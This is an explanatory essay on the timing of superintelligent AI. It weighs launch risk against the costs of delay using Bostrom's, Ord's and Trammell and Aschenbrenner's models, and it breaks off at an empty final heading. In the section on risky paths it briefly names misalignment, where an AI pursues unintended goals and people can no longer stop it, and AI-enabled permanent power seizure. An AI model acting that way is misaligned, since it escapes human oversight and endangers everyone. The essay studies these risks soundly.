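# Reaching technological maturity sooner versus the existential risk of faster AI development

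## The choice between sooner and safer

Superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, could give humanity most of the technology it will ever have, decades or centuries before human researchers would develop it unaided. It could also kill everyone, and that danger may well be greater if developers build the AI in a hurry. Philosophers and economists have tried to work out how much danger is worth accepting to get the technology sooner, and how long it makes sense to wait for the danger to fall. Their answers differ widely. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, how much would be lost by waiting, and whose lives count.

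### Technological maturity and existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines technological maturity as the stage at which a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. For people now alive, the most important benefits would be medical. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that superintelligence could devise cures for all diseases and therapies that return the old and sick to youthful health. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) describes a much more distant future, in which a civilisation settles other star systems and supports a population many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

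Humanity may reach technological maturity in any case. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, conjectures that it would obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease. This does not make it futile to try to steer technology, although some scientists infer as much from this sort of premise, on the grounds that somebody will build whatever can be built. Effort might cease, most obviously because of a catastrophe, and even a technology that is bound to come can do more or less harm depending on when it comes, who builds it and in what circumstances. Bostrom also points out that hardly anyone raises the futility objection when a government proposes to spend more on research, although it would apply equally well.

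An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's potential. People could survive some existential catastrophes, such as a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed billions but left the survivors able to rebuild would not be an existential catastrophe. Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe.

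AI could bring technological maturity much sooner by making research effort grow faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the world's total research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort could grow far faster. By the paper's estimate, models of a given ability become about ten times cheaper to run each year, and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold, so developers could run some 25 times as many equally able copies from one year to the next. This makes little difference to the total while AI does only a small share of the world's research. If these trends last until AI systems do as much research as all humans together, total effort would begin to grow at close to the AI rate, and the paper forecasts a century of technological progress in less than ten years.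 Progress would be uneven, because mathematics and computational biology can advance through reasoning and simulation, whereas drug development and particle physics have to wait for slow or expensive experiments.

### Two risky paths

People who want to stop AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that this comparison leaves out what happens to those who decline to play. He prefers the comparison to a patient with a fatal disease who is considering dangerous surgery, and says the choice is "between different risky trajectories".

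One path is to launch early. The launch is the large-scale deployment of superintelligent AI, which the models treat as a single event. Deployment would probably be gradual, with many companies releasing one system after another. Bostrom acknowledges this, but thinks that a single launch date makes the structure of the problem easier to see, and that the same structure should apply to more complicated cases. Launch risk, p, is the probability that launching at a given time causes an existential catastrophe, and p0 is its value today. The best-known potential cause is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers never intended and people can no longer stop it. An obedient system could also lead to catastrophe if whoever controlled it used it to seize power permanently.

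Waiting also does harm. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and some of them would have lived if a technologically mature civilisation's medicine had come in time. The survivors go without its other benefits for longer. Humanity also remains exposed to dangers that advanced AI might have helped to contain, such as engineered pandemics and wars between great powers. Bostrom expects this exposure to grow as other powerful technologies appear.

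Waiting can make the launch of superintelligence safer. In 2014 Bostrom gave two main reasons to expect the danger to decline over several decades. First, researchers had only recently recognised the problem of controlling a superintelligence, and most of the best ideas for solving it were less than about ten years old, so there was reason to expect many more. Second, a later launch would give governments time to become better at cooperating and the public time to understand large risks better, although how much this would help depends on how optimistic one is about such trends. Delay is not enough by itself, because somebody has to do the research and governments can also become worse at cooperating.

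The models represent all of this with a rate of safety progress, r, the continuous rate at which waiting lowers launch risk. After t years of waiting, launch risk is p(t) = p0·e^(−rt), where p0 is the launch risk today. A fall of 10% a year corresponds to r = 0.105. Because the fall is proportional, each year of waiting lowers the risk by less than the year before. If launch risk were 20% today, it would be 18% after one year, about 12% after five and about 7% after ten.

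### Risks of staying and risks of moving

Comparing a danger that accumulates with one that comes all at once requires a measure of risk per unit of time. The models use the hazard rate, which is the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The death rate is a familiar example, and in rich countries it is roughly 0.05 to 0.08% a year for healthy people in their early twenties. The symbol h stands for humanity's hazard rate for existential catastrophe, and the background hazard is the part of h that does not come from the launch. A hazard that looks negligible in any one year can add up to a large risk over long periods. An illustrative constant hazard of 0.1% a year gives about a 1% chance of catastrophe over a decade, almost 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

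A state risk lasts as long as a dangerous situation does, so the total risk grows with the time spent in it. A farmer whose only land lies on an old minefield, for example, runs far less risk by leaving after one season than by staying for twenty. For humanity, the standard example is asteroids. *State vs. step risk*, on the EA Forum (a discussion site of the effective altruism movement), explains that an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, unless someone learns to deflect it. Bostrom also classes nuclear war as a state risk, because its cumulative probability rises for as long as rival countries have no authority above them.

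A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from making a change and not from waiting. A hiker who must jump across a gap in a mountain path faces one, and the danger is over once the hiker lands. A run-up, better boots or a plank would make the crossing safer, but spending longer in the air would not. Crossing a minefield once can also be a step risk, because the traveller takes about the same number of footsteps at any pace. Bostrom remarks that running twice as fast does not halve the danger. He suggests that creating superintelligence would be similar if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly. The risk would then depend on how well people had prepared, and perhaps hardly at all on whether the change took twenty milliseconds or twenty hours.

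State risk is a reason to hurry if the situation ahead is safer than the present one. Transition risk does not generally favour haste or delay, because it depends on how well prepared people are when they take the step. AI poses both kinds of risk. The launch is the clearest case of a transition risk, but existing AI systems can already help people to build weapons or destabilise governments. That danger persists for as long as the world has those systems without adequate defences, and a pause before the launch prolongs it.

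A model of the trade-off combines these quantities into a risk cutoff, p*. Under the model, launching is the better choice if the launch risk is below p*, and waiting or refusing is better if it is above. The cutoff depends partly on how good or bad the modeller takes each outcome to be, so unlike p and h, it cannot be measured by studying AI systems or asteroids. Two people who agree that launch risk is 10% today may still disagree about launching if one has a cutoff of 5% and the other 30%.

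### Whether, when and how fast

"AI should slow down" can answer several questions, and people often treat an argument about one of them as if it settled another.

Bostrom argues mainly against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Others hold that even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would justify an indefinite moratorium. An indefinite ban need not be permanent, however. Bostrom reads Yudkowsky and Soares as wanting humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, so part of their disagreement with him is about when to build it rather than whether to build it at all.

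When to launch superintelligence is a separate question from whether to launch it, because waiting may allow a launch under better conditions. Showing that taking the gamble is better than never building superintelligence would not help us choose between launching in 2030 and in 2050. Similarly, a good argument against launching at a 10% risk is not an argument against launching if the risk ever falls to 1%.

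The remaining question is how fast to move at each stage before launch. Bostrom distinguishes two stages. Phase 1 runs from now until developers have a system they could technically deploy, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause before deploying it at scale. A launch ten years from now might follow ten years of slow development and no pause, or eight years of faster development and two of testing, and the risk at launch may differ between the two. The length of Phase 1 depends largely on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition, while a pause in Phase 2 may be up to a small number of company leaders or officials. Bostrom adds that nobody fully controls either phase, so finding the best launch date in a model does not settle what policy to adopt.

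The pace of progress can matter even apart from its effect on the launch date. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything, and observes that it would change nothing because the same events would follow in the same order, only faster. Faster research is different because people do not speed up with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the difficulty by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its real speed, with the Cuban missile crisis over in 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. The paper argues that decisions become harder when there is less time to make them and the stakes are just as high, but it does not conclude that rapid progress is worse overall than slow progress.

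### Existing people and everyone who might live

Answering any of these questions requires first deciding whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist matter. On the impersonal view, the interests of all the people who might exist later matter equally, so bringing happy people into existence is itself a great good.

Philosophers differ slightly on whom the person-affecting view counts. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts existing people and those who will come into existence whatever we decide. The second group is small, as he had already explained in *Astronomical Waste*. Any action with a significant effect on the future changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg, so after a while different people are born. In his 2026 paper, he counts only existing people.

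Person-affecting and impersonal views weigh the same outcomes differently. Extinction next year would kill about eight billion people. On a person-affecting view, the loss is the rest of those people's lives, including any extra centuries that advanced medicine might have given them. On an impersonal view, the loss also includes every life that would have followed. With a delay of fifty years, many people now alive would die before the benefits came, and on a person-affecting view nothing makes up for that. On an impersonal view their deaths still count, but others are born in the meantime, and humanity loses a short stretch at the start of a future that might last for billions of years.

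A person-affecting utilitarian has reasons to want both speed and safety. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that such a person has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe. The balance can shift toward safety. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, includes the observation that once existing people have a reasonable chance of very long lives through some other technology, they have much more to lose from a reckless launch.

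Few people hold either view in its pure form. Parents want their children to have good lives, and many people would be sorry to see humanity end even after their own deaths. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reply defends studying the person-affecting view by itself because it may be part of a more plausible and more complicated ethics. Bostrom writes in his preface to the online version that the paper leaves out the impersonal analysis, and that anyone who wants to know which timeline would be best all things considered would have to add it, along with other factors.

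## What delay costs the long-run future

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that a delay would mean the loss of an enormous number of future lives on the impersonal view. He still concluded that anyone who cares about those lives should put safety far ahead of speed.

### The lives lost with each second of delay

An advanced civilisation could use the energy stars give off to support people living good lives. Until one exists, that energy goes to waste. To estimate how many people it could support, Bostrom considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He takes the supercluster to contain about ten trillion (10^13) stars.

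His lower estimate assumes that the inhabitants would be ordinary biological humans. If an average star could support about ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 at a time. If each person lives for a century, or about three billion seconds, then every century without settlement means the loss of 10^23 possible lives, more than ten trillion per second.

The higher estimate assumes that minds could run on computers. Bostrom uses published designs for computers powered by a star to estimate that each star could support 10^42 operations per second. He estimates that the human brain performs at most 10^17 operations per second, and thinks that simulating realistic surroundings for it would add little. Each star could therefore run 10^25 minds at once, and the supercluster 10^38. Each century of delay would lose about 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 a second.

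Bostrom also mentions the astronomer Milan Ćirković's figure of at least 10^46 lives a century, which is based on the rate at which usable energy in the supercluster degrades. Bostrom does not rely on this figure because it holds only if a civilisation could put all of that energy to good use, and no known technology comes close to making that possible. In *Forecast for the Next Eon*, Ćirković argues more generally that cosmology could become a practical matter much sooner than people assume.

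These lives never begin, so their loss counts only on the impersonal view. On that view, settling sooner seems to be the most important cause, since settling one second earlier would add ten trillion lives even on the lower estimate.

But this assumes that settlement will happen at all. An existential catastrophe would eliminate all of its value, whereas a delay would lose only a small part, because galaxies last for billions of years and people can realistically change the date of settlement by years or decades. Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He therefore advises utilitarians who count everyone to focus on minimising existential risk rather than on when settlement happens.

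### How much delay a percentage point is worth

Bostrom gives the figure of 10 million years without the working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that a mature civilisation would produce the same value, v, in every year until some fixed date T years from now, and that humanity has a probability S of surviving to build it. The expected value of the future is S·v·T. A delay of d years removes d years from the beginning and leaves the end where it was. If the delay also raises the probability of survival by ΔS, the expected value becomes (S + ΔS)·v·(T − d). The two are equal when

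d = T·ΔS / (S + ΔS)

With a future of one billion years, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% is worth a delay of about 12 million years. Going from 99% to 100% is worth 10 million years, and going from 50% to 51% is worth almost 20 million. Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million years" therefore fits a usable future of about a billion years, and a future ten times as long would justify ten times the delay. A one-year delay loses a billionth of a billion-year future, so it is worth accepting for any proportional improvement in the chance of survival greater than one in a billion.

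The value of each year, v, has dropped out of the formula because a larger population increases the loss from delay and the loss from extinction in the same proportion. Bostrom's two estimates differ by a factor of 10^15, depending on whether computers can support minds, but a given improvement in safety justifies the same delay under both. The figure of ten trillion lives a second is therefore a poor guide to action on its own.

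The formula gives the longest delay worth accepting for a given gain in safety, which may be far longer than the best delay. Suppose launch risk starts at 20% and falls each year by 10% of its current level. The first year of waiting lowers it to 18%, which is enough to justify a delay of up to 24 million years, though it takes only one. Later years lower the risk by less. After about 160 years, launch risk would be roughly one in 100 million, and another year would lower it by about one in a billion, which is also the fraction of the future's value lost by waiting a year. Waiting any longer would do more harm than good. This assumes that launch risk keeps falling at the same rate throughout and that nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. Both assumptions favor delay.

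### How fast the reachable universe shrinks

Delay also reduces how much of the universe we could ever reach, because the accelerating expansion of space carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates the rate of this loss in *The Edges of Our Universe*. Something leaving Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach any place that is now within 16.5 billion light years, a region with about 20 billion galaxies. The radius of this region shrinks by about one light year every year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the region loses about three parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year, or roughly one part in five billion.

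The loss is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second, but this is a tiny proportion of the total. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 50 million years would lose 1%, and around a billion years would lose 20%. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies that gravity holds together in our own group would remain within reach. The proportions are similar for any spacecraft faster than about 2% of the speed of light, although slower ones would reach far fewer galaxies in total.

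Ord, like Bostrom, compares the loss from delay with the benefit of reducing risk. A year's delay is worth it if it improves the chance of setting out at all by one part in five billion, or if it makes the spacecraft faster or the resulting civilisation better by the same proportion. A 1% proportional improvement in survival would justify waiting about 50 million years, roughly five times Bostrom's figure. Bostrom counts the time during which stars burn unused, whereas Ord counts the places that a later departure could never reach. Their results are still within a factor of ten of each other, which is some reassurance that the conclusion does not depend on the details.

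The starlight lost to delay may matter less than Bostrom suggests. According to Ord, stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. If a civilisation could use this or a similar source, the starlight it missed before arriving would be an insignificant part of the energy available. Waiting could even help a civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible, because the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. In 500 billion years the same energy might support a trillion times as much computation. Ord calls this an upper limit, since hardware may never work at such temperatures, and he notes that other researchers have disputed the strategy. If waiting did work, the only urgent task would be to secure the matter before it drifted out of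 reach.

All these figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the dark energy that drives the acceleration has a constant density. Observations agree with the model to within about 10% but do not rule out alternatives. In one alternative, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, and an ambitious civilisation might have much less time. In another, expansion would not accelerate in the long run, and travellers could reach an unlimited number of galaxies.

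### What the conclusion depends on

Bostrom assumes that the future lives would be worth living. He considers this a weak assumption, because people usually think today's lives are, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster should be able to provide at least tolerable conditions. If the lives were mostly miserable, the same argument would favour delay, and survival would be worse than extinction.

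He also assumes that value adds up, so that one person's happiness counts just as much when many other people are happy. He allows for exceptions. For example, someone who values diversity, to which each additional person contributes less, would reach a similar conclusion as long as a significant part of what they value does add up. The exchange rate requires a weaker assumption. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* treats the value of the future as the area under a curve of value over time, which requires value to add up across years but not across the people alive in any one year. Someone who thinks a trillion happy people are hardly better than a billion can therefore still use this framework.

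The framework excludes some views. One gives less and less weight to each additional person who ever lives. On that view, a delay loses little value, because it removes lives from a total that is already huge, while extinction now would forfeit the next lives, which count for more than later ones. The case for prioritizing safety would then be even stronger. On another view, the value of history is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. A short delay would hardly change an average taken over billions of years, and extinction would matter only to the extent that future lives would have been better or worse than past ones.

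Discounting, which gives less weight to value the later it comes, weakens the case for delay far more. At a discount rate of 1% a year, an endless stream of constant value is worth only 100 times its first year's value. Raising survival from 80% to 81% then justifies a delay of about fifteen months, compared with 12 million years without discounting. Bostrom writes that his conclusion can tolerate some discounting, but exchange rates in the millions of years require a minute discount rate. Ord rejects discounting of this kind. He accepts that there are good reasons to discount money, since people can invest it and later generations may be richer, but thinks these do not apply to happiness itself. He also cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when somebody else received a benefit.

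A persistent risk of extinction has much the same effect as a discount rate. If humanity faced a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, both before and after reaching maturity, its expected future would be 1,000 years, and the same percentage point of survival would be worth about twelve years of delay. The argument for very long delays therefore depends on the risk falling almost to zero after the present period. One reason it might is that a civilisation with independent settlements around many stars would be hard to destroy.

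The exchange rate depends on how long the future lasts, not on how large it is, so space settlement matters less to it than one might expect. If people never leave Earth, delay no longer loses ten trillion lives a second, because Earth already has about as many people as Bostrom allots to an average star. But Earth should remain habitable for roughly another billion years, so a percentage point of risk is still worth the same 12 million years of delay. If humanity lasted only a million years, a typical lifespan for a species, a percentage point would be worth about 12,000 years, which is longer than anyone is proposing to delay AI.

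### Progress that brings the end closer

The discussion so far has moved the beginning of humanity's future but kept its end fixed. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks what follows if the end moves too. He imagines science, technology, institutions and moral norms all reaching each stage a year earlier than they otherwise would. This looks like a lasting benefit because progress has tended to make lives longer, freer and more prosperous, so people at almost any later date would be better off.

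Whether faster progress is a benefit depends on what finally ends humanity. Faster progress won't change when the sun burns out or a supervolcano erupts, but it could bring forward an end caused by war, exhausted resources or institutional decay. In the simplest case, a technology is so destructive that extinction soon follows its discovery, so discovering it a year earlier brings extinction a year earlier.

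Suppose humanity has four years left, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and any further years would also be worth 4. The table shows what happens if all progress comes a year early or a year late.

| Change | Value of each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 |
| Progress a year early, end fixed | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 13 |
| Progress a year early, end also a year early | 2, 3, 4 | 9 |
| Progress a year late, end fixed | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 7 |
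| Progress a year late, end also a year late | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 11 |

If the end date is fixed, faster progress replaces a year worth 1 with a year worth 4. If the end comes a year earlier too, the year worth 1 is lost without replacement. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best music sooner but hears less music. In general, advancing progress by a short time δt gains about (v_end − v_0)·δt if the end is fixed and loses v_0·δt if the end moves earlier by the same amount, where v_0 is the value of a year now and v_end is the value of a year at the end.

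Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely, and stresses that he is not arguing that progress is bad. He argues that even careful histories of rising living standards cannot settle the matter. Economic models often hide the problem through the assumption that the future never ends, which means there is always another year to bring forward. Ord likens this to a Ponzi scheme in which the debt never falls due.

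Uncertainty about whether the end date is fixed may be enough to justify advancing progress. If the final years are ten times as good as present ones, advancing progress is worthwhile in expectation if there is more than a 10% chance that the date is fixed. The general threshold is v_0/v_end, which is 25% in the example above. If value grows with population, the threshold would be minuscule on Bostrom's figures, because a settled supercluster would hold more than ten trillion times as many people as the Earth does now. Ord's objection is therefore hardest to answer when the future is only moderately better than the present, as in ordinary economic arguments for growth. On Bostrom's figures, advancing progress is still worthwhile in expectation, although an argument that relied on a one-in-ten-trillion chance would persuade few people.

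In *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a Progress Forum discussion, one commenter's first reaction was that Ord seemed to assume a discount rate of zero. Ord does assume this, and he accepts that discounting would give a different argument for progress. But if progress shortens the future, that argument amounts to taking from people at the end of history to benefit people who live earlier, and he doubts that advocates of progress want to defend this.

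Another reply, from a reader on the EA Forum, is that an accelerating society still passes through the intermediate levels of progress, and the value it produces on the way counts. This is right, but counting that value reduces the loss without eliminating it. Suppose that acceleration shortens the first year of the example to six months and the end also comes six months earlier. The first stage now contributes 0.5 and the total is 9.5, which is better than 9 but still worse than 10. As long as the present is worth having, spending less time in it is a loss unless something is added later. Someone who thinks that the world currently contains more suffering than happiness, perhaps because of factory farming, would want to hurry through it instead.

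The argument also works without a strict timetable. Suppose the chance of extinction in any year depends only on how advanced humanity is. The expected value of the future is the value produced before humanity reaches the next level of progress, plus the chance of reaching that level multiplied by the value expected from then on. Jumping straight to the next level loses the value produced before it but avoids the risk of extinction on the way. Because so much lies ahead, avoiding even a small risk could outweigh that loss, which is why some people believe acceleration can lower total risk.

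A year's lead might also fade. Some critics doubt that anything we do now will predictably affect welfare more than a few centuries ahead. A lead that fades would still have value, and it would remove the worry about the end date. In the example, a lead that disappears after two years gives values of 2, 3, 3 and 4, or 12 in total, and humanity ends when it would have ended anyway. Ord thinks Bostrom had this kind of change in mind in 2003. Earlier settlement would let humanity reach its full size sooner, but the stars would still go out at the same time. So Bostrom was right to count delay as a loss for a civilisation that lasts until the stars fail, but delay may be a benefit for one that its own inventions will destroy.

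### The pace of progress and its direction

Even where reaching a long plateau a year earlier is valuable, the gain is the same whether the plateau lasts a million years or a billion, whereas a better chance of survival is worth more the longer the future is. Ord estimates that a one-year advance in a million-year future is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near term. The improvement in survival looks much easier to achieve, since advancing everything by a year might take an effort comparable to a year's work by everyone alive.

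A permanent increase in the speed of progress, by contrast, could rival the benefit of reducing risk. If humanity could always do in 100 years what would otherwise take 101, its lead would keep growing. But if faster progress also brought humanity's end forward, the harm would grow too, to about 1% of the value of the entire future. Ord suspects that most apparent speed-ups only bring forward something that would have happened anyway. Agriculture began independently in at least five places. If Bostrom is right that humanity will reach technological maturity unless research effectively stops, then building AI early also changes only when humanity gets there, not the long-run speed of progress.

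Changing the direction of progress can matter much more than changing its speed. Ord uses the term "differential progress" for advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, such as defensive technology relative to weapons, or moral and institutional progress relative to science. This can change how long humanity lasts or how good its future is, as well as when things happen. If advancing everything together would be harmful, and advancing some parts would be good, then advancing only the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything.

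*A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, makes a similar distinction for good deeds in general. Curing a child's blindness has an immediate benefit, may speed up economic development very slightly, and may also change its course. Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme change of course, but Beckstead thinks smaller changes could also matter more than speed. In Ord's framework, making every future year 1% better is worth as much as a 1% proportional increase in the chance of survival. It is hard to find an improvement that would not have come about later anyway. Ord thinks better values might qualify if humanity's values will become fixed at some point.

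A pause in AI development can delay humanity's progress, change its course, or both. If all research stopped for a year and then resumed where it had left off, humanity would have the same prospects a year later, and whether that was good or bad would depend on what eventually ends its future. If safety research continued while the rest of the field paused, and this raised the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, the expected gain in a billion-year future would be about 12 million times the expected loss from the year's delay.

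## Dangers that build up while we wait

Pausing AI development would leave humanity exposed to nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and other existing threats to its survival, and a longer pause would increase the chance that one of them destroys it. The economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that anyone who wants humanity to survive should therefore usually want technology to advance faster. Their argument is about technology as a whole, and it is weaker when the danger comes from introducing a new technology, as many people fear with superintelligence.

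### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined many civilisations going through the same stages. Each discovers science, which gives it the power to destroy itself. Some place limits on what their members may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives the name "time of perils hypothesis" to the claim that humanity faces several centuries of high existential risk, after which, if it survives, the risk becomes small.

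Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the probability that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe of its own making as

S = e^(−H)

Here H is the cumulative risk, the area under a graph of the hazard rate over all future time. If the hazard rate were 0.1% a year for 400 years and zero afterwards, H would be 0.4 and the chance of survival 67%. Survival can be likely even if the hazard rate never reaches zero. If it started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, H would be only 0.14 and the chance of survival 87%. But if it stayed at 0.1% for ever, H would be infinite and catastrophe certain. The same is true if the hazard rate falls too slowly, for example in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed. So if the hazard rate is high today, humanity can have a very long future only if it is living through a time of perils, a temporary period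 of high risk.

### Less time at each dangerous stage

In the paper's simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, which includes vaccines as well as weapons. Humanity moves through a fixed sequence of levels and can change only how fast it moves. Each level adds its hazard rate multiplied by the time humanity spends there. A stage with a hazard rate of 0.2% a year adds 0.1 to the cumulative risk if it lasts fifty years, and 0.05 if it lasts twenty-five. In symbols,

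H = ∫ h(A)/Ȧ dA

where A is the level of technology, h(A) is the hazard rate at that level and Ȧ is the speed at which A rises.

In this model, faster progress can never reduce the chance of survival. If H is finite, spending less time at any level makes H smaller. If H is infinite, catastrophe is certain and a temporary burst of progress doesn't change that, although a permanent acceleration might make H finite. Faster progress doesn't reduce the chance of survival even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one, because humanity had to face those dangers at some point and would now face them for less time. People living through the burst would still see the danger rise, and might blame the faster progress.

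Those people might still have good reason to object. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that concern for the short term can justify slowing technology down. Bringing a dangerous period forward from 2100 to 2040 may improve humanity's prospects, but it would also expose many people alive today to a danger they would not otherwise have lived to see. On a person-affecting view, the benefit to later generations does not count, so it cannot offset this added risk.

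Stagnation is the worst choice in this model because the hazard rate stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological hazards again. After enough repetitions of that century, one would presumably end in catastrophe. Aschenbrenner's *Securing posterity*, in the magazine Works in Progress, makes a similar argument for general readers. A Progress Forum post, *Safe stasis fallacy*, adds that society would keep changing even if technology did not. Delaying nuclear plants, for example, led to more coal use because economies kept growing, though opponents of nuclear power had not campaigned for coal.

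However, a catastrophe that is certain to happen eventually may still be a long way off. With a constant hazard rate of 0.001% a year, humanity has a 99% chance of lasting another thousand years. A comment in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* similarly objects that if risk is low today and a high peak lies ahead, stagnation might be better than climbing the "risk mountain". Under the model, this could be right if we care about the next thousand years but wrong if we care about the next billion.

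### Why a richer society might be safer

Nothing so far explains why the hazard rate should ever fall. If technology has made the world more dangerous up to now, speeding it up would mean trusting that the trend will reverse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect this: safety is a luxury. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety". Some economists think pollution follows the same pattern, rising as a country industrialises and falling once its citizens are rich enough to care about clean air. They call this an environmental Kuznets curve, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner call their version an existential risk Kuznets curve.

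Their second model includes a planner, an idealised government that decides what fraction x of potential consumption people actually enjoy. Society gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky production methods or paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

h = c·A^α·x^β

where c is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard rate, and β measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it. The model assumes that β is greater than α. This means that a society could always make itself safer by holding its consumption steady and devoting all further gains to safety. If it could not, the only way to survive would be to let consumption fall towards zero, which would itself destroy civilisation.

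The result also depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before (about 71% as much when γ is 1.5), and well-being approaches a ceiling.

At first, the planner sacrifices nothing and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once society is rich enough, the planner starts cutting consumption for safety. From then on, the benefit of consuming 1% more must equal the expected harm from the extra risk, which is proportional to the hazard rate multiplied by the value of the future. If γ is above 1, that benefit shrinks as people get richer, while the value of the future levels off. The hazard rate must therefore fall too, and it falls fast enough to keep H finite. If γ is below 1, the benefit and the value of the future grow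 together, and the hazard rate settles at a constant level that eventually destroys humanity. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep H finite.

Long-run survival is therefore possible only if γ is above 1. It does not require the planner to care much about the distant future. Survival is still possible if the planner discounts future well-being at 2% a year, because people alive now and soon afterwards also want to be safe.

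Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with γ at 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate from macroeconomics, and technology growing by 2% a year. They set today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year, a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. In the simulation, the hazard rate keeps rising for about 25 years, to just under 0.2%, and then declines, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving from now on.

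They then suppose that technology suddenly leaps ten years ahead. Humanity skips the next ten years of risk, which lowers H by about 0.011 and multiplies the chance of survival by 1.011, raising it by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65% to nearly 66%. The gain is small for a leap that would raise the world's productive capacity by 22%. Reducing the hazard rate by less than 3% of its value at every future date would improve the chance of survival by the same amount.

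By the same rough arithmetic, if a new AI system produced the ten-year leap, a launch risk of just over 1% would cancel the gain in survival. If superintelligence instead ended all other dangers at once, launching it would give humanity better chances than never launching it at any launch risk below 35%, though waiting for a safer launch might be better still. The case for speed therefore depends heavily on whether advanced AI would end the other dangers or only move humanity further along its path.

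Expecting faster growth can also make people safer before that growth arrives. A more prosperous future is worth more, so the planner sacrifices more to protect it. Slower growth has the opposite effect, and catastrophe can become certain even while technology keeps improving. With the values used in the simulation, if technology grows in proportion to a power of time, that power must be greater than five for humanity to have any chance of long-run survival.

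The safe future in this model is heavily regulated. In the long run of the simulation, technology grows by 2% a year but consumption grows by only 0.8%, because society devotes an ever larger share of what it could produce to safety. The share that people consume halves roughly every 58 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn readers not to treat their result as an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since growth reduces risk in the model largely by bringing severe regulation sooner.

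### Safety that improves with the calendar

In both models, everything that affects safety either speeds up along with technology or responds to it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample. The hazard rate is again the product of technology and policy, h = A·x, but x falls as 1/(1 + t)² however fast technology advances. This decline might represent laws and safety practices that improve each year.

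If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k − 2). For any k below 1, the cumulative risk H is 1/(1 − k). When k is 0.5, H is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. When k is 1.5, the hazard rate still falls every year, but too slowly, so H is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Stopping technology, with k at zero, gives a 37% chance, the best result for any k that is not negative. The percentages have no meaning outside the example, but the order is the reverse of what the simple model gave, because in this model faster growth leaves fewer years to prepare for each new danger.

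Treaties and public understanding may depend on the calendar in this way, because diplomats and voters do not think faster when research speeds up. The rate of safety progress, r, also ties safety to the calendar, because it makes launch risk fall with each year of waiting. Using r to choose a launch date therefore means assuming something closer to the counterexample than to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main models. Which assumption is more accurate depends on how much of the work that makes AI safe would continue if AI advanced more slowly.

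### When the danger comes from moving

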